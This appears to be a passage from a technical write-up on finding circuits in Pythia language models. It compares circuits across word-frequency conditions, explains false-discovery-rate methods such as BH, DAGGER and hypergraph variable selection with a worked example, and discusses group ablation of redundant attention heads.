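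Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, averaging 0.385 versus 0.366 in Pythia-1.4B. The difference was statistically reliable in all five models. A researcher who compared only the edges might conclude that the model processes rare and common words by different mechanisms.

Performance tests suggest that the five conditions largely share a mechanism. The study started with a core of edges common to all five and added edges that appeared in only one. These edges improved accuracy on the other conditions 81 to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three conditions closed 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit.

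Instability across runs was also a poor sign that an edge was a false discovery. Around 90% of the edges specific to one condition appeared in only one of its three runs. But adding them to the core raised accuracy on their own condition by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 1 to 3 points. The network probably has several interchangeable routes, and each search keeps a different selection of them.

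A control experiment showed that the method can detect separate mechanisms. It used six small transformers that had learned two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

The evidence does not rule out slight specialisation by word frequency. Condition-specific edges helped their own condition by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than they helped the other conditions. The paper attributes this to the ablation method, because the advantage almost vanished when ablation set activations to zero. But circuits in the three largest models barely worked under zero ablation, so there was little advantage to detect. With mean ablation, the advantage was not statistically significant, but it was larger in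 those three models, at about 5 to 7 points.

The study applies BH at 5% to its statistical comparisons. In a replication on subject-verb agreement, for example, it tested in each of the five models whether circuits did better on their own frequency band. The band labels could be shuffled into 216 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/216. Only Pythia-410M showed a significant advantage, with a p-value of 1/216 before BH correction across the five models and 5/216, or 0.023, after it. The correction limits false claims about such comparisons, but it does not control the share of unnecessary edges in each circuit, because ACDC selected the edges with a fixed cutoff.

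Claims about edges have to be tested by evaluating individual edges, but many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit includes any one of them. Evaluating the common core this way raised its accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points because it restored edges that the search had left out.

### Reporting an edge only if its parents pass

BH doesn't account for how hypotheses relate to each other, so it may report an edge without the edges that connect it to the output. *DAGGER* (Ramdas, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents an FDR method for hypotheses that form a directed graph without cycles. The method tests a hypothesis only after reporting all of its parents.

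At each level, a hypothesis passes if its p-value is at most

q × (ℓ/L) × (m + r + R − 1)/m.

Here q is the target FDR, R is the number of discoveries at earlier levels, and r is the number at the current level. L is the number of hypotheses in the whole graph that have no children, ℓ is the number of those below this hypothesis, and m is the number of hypotheses in its branch, including itself. A hypothesis with two parents counts half towards each. The method uses the largest r for which at least r hypotheses pass. If the graph has no arrows, ℓ and m are both 1 and the formula reduces to the BH threshold.

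In one example circuit, the input feeds components B and C, B feeds C and D, and C and D feed the output. The researcher works backwards from the output, so the parents of an edge into C are the edges that leave C. With a target of 10%, the tests might go as follows.

| Level | Edge | Parents | p-value | Threshold | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C → output | none | 0.001 | 0.096 | yes |
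| 1 | D → output | none | 0.030 | 0.035 | yes |
| 2 | B → C | C → output | 0.004 | 0.058 | yes |
| 2 | B → D | D → output | 0.20 | 0.058 | no |
| 2 | input → C | C → output | 0.40 | 0.15 | no |
| 3 | input → B | B → C and B → D | 0.002 | – | not tested |

For D → output, the branch contains that edge, all of B → D, and half of input → B, so m = 2.5 and ℓ = 0.5. Two hypotheses, input → C and input → B, have no children, so L = 2. With r = 2 and R = 0, the threshold is 0.1 × 0.25 × 3.5/2.5 = 0.035.

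DAGGER reports three edges, which do not connect the input to the output. BH would report four, including input → B, which completes the path through B and C. DAGGER never tests that edge because one of its two parents failed, although one working route should be enough for a circuit. Ramdas and colleagues leave to future work a rule that requires only one parent to pass.

DAGGER is better suited to nested groups, such as a layer, the heads in it, and the edges into each head. Every hypothesis then has at most one parent. The researcher can ablate whole layers first and skip everything inside any layer that fails its test, which saves many model runs. But this could miss a head if another head in the same layer cancels its effect.

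The standard procedure controls the FDR when p-values are independent or positively dependent. A version with stricter thresholds controls it under any dependence, and does not always lose much power. In an analysis of 307 overlapping gene sets in leukaemia patients, Ramdas and colleagues made 195 discoveries with the standard procedure and 177 with the stricter version.

### Counting overlapping groups

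Nested groups can make a list look more accurate than it is. Suppose DAGGER reports a layer, one head in that layer, and two edges into that head, and one of the edges is false. The proportion of false discoveries is one in four for the whole list but one in two for the edges, which are the most specific claims.

Organ, Kenney and Gu (2026), in *Hypergraph Variable Selection with False Discovery Rate Control*, criticise DAGGER for not adjusting its definition of the FDR to such relationships. They propose a different way to count discoveries, which also works for groups that overlap without being nested. Their method is for regression with correlated variables, where the data may show that A or B predicts the outcome without showing which. The null hypothesis for a set is that it contains no real predictors, so rejecting the null means that at least one member is real.

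The size of a list depends on how many possibilities it rules out:

size = log₂(combinations of predictors possible before / combinations possible after).

Selecting one variable halves the possibilities and counts as 1. Selecting the pair {A, B} rules out only the case where neither is a predictor, leaving three of four combinations, so it counts as log₂(4/3), or 0.415. Selecting both {A, B} and {A, C} leaves five of eight combinations and counts as 0.678. This is less than the count for a single variable because A alone could explain both results.

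The generalised FDR is the expected share of this size that comes from false rejections. For example, a list of one variable and a separate pair has a total size of 1.415. A false pair would account for 29% of that size, and a false single variable for 71%.

Overlapping pairs are useful when each variable correlates with its neighbours, because separate groups would split up some neighbours. Organ and colleagues simulated linear regressions with 300 variables, 100 of them real predictors, and tested every variable and every pair. The version that assumes positive dependence kept the generalised FDR below the 5% target and had more power than BH. The advantage over methods restricted to non-overlapping groups was clearest for variables that correlated along a line or across a grid.

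Testing all pairs is practical only for a shortlist of edges. Pythia-70M has 875,826 pairs of edges, and Pythia-1.4B, with 80,581 edges, has over three billion.

### What a group discovery says about its members

In regression, selecting a pair means at least one member is a real predictor. The same conclusion can be wrong for ablation. In the earlier example of two redundant heads, the pair is a true discovery even though each head is a null candidate on its own.

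A group-level discovery is therefore evidence that ablating the group's components together changes the score. It doesn't show which components are responsible or how many contribute. Ablating a larger group that contains these components might still have no effect, because ablating the added ones could shift the score in the opposite direction and cancel the change.

That last problem matters for the hypergraph method, which assumes that rejecting the null hypothesis for a set also rejects it for every set that contains it. One solution is to define a set's null hypothesis as the claim that no combination of its members has an effect. Evidence against a pair is then also evidence against any set that contains the pair. Organ and colleagues tested their method only on regressions, so it still needs testing on circuits.

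The p-value for a group of possibly redundant components has to come from ablating them together. DAGGER also allows the Simes method, which combines the members' own p-values. For two members, the Simes p-value is the smaller of the higher p-value and twice the lower one. If the two redundant heads have individual p-values of 0.6 and 0.8, the Simes p-value is 0.8, and the test misses their joint effect.

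A top-down procedure that uses joint ablation handles redundancy well. It correctly reports that the pair of heads matters, then tests each head separately and stops when neither passes. A screen of single heads would have reported nothing.

Large groups pass easily because ablating any ten heads is likely to do some damage. Comparing each group with random groups of the same size helps, but a group with one important head and nine that contribute nothing can still pass. To find which heads contribute, a researcher can ablate the whole group and restore one head at a time on new prompts, as in the two-head example. For a group of ten, this adds ten tests, which need their own correction.
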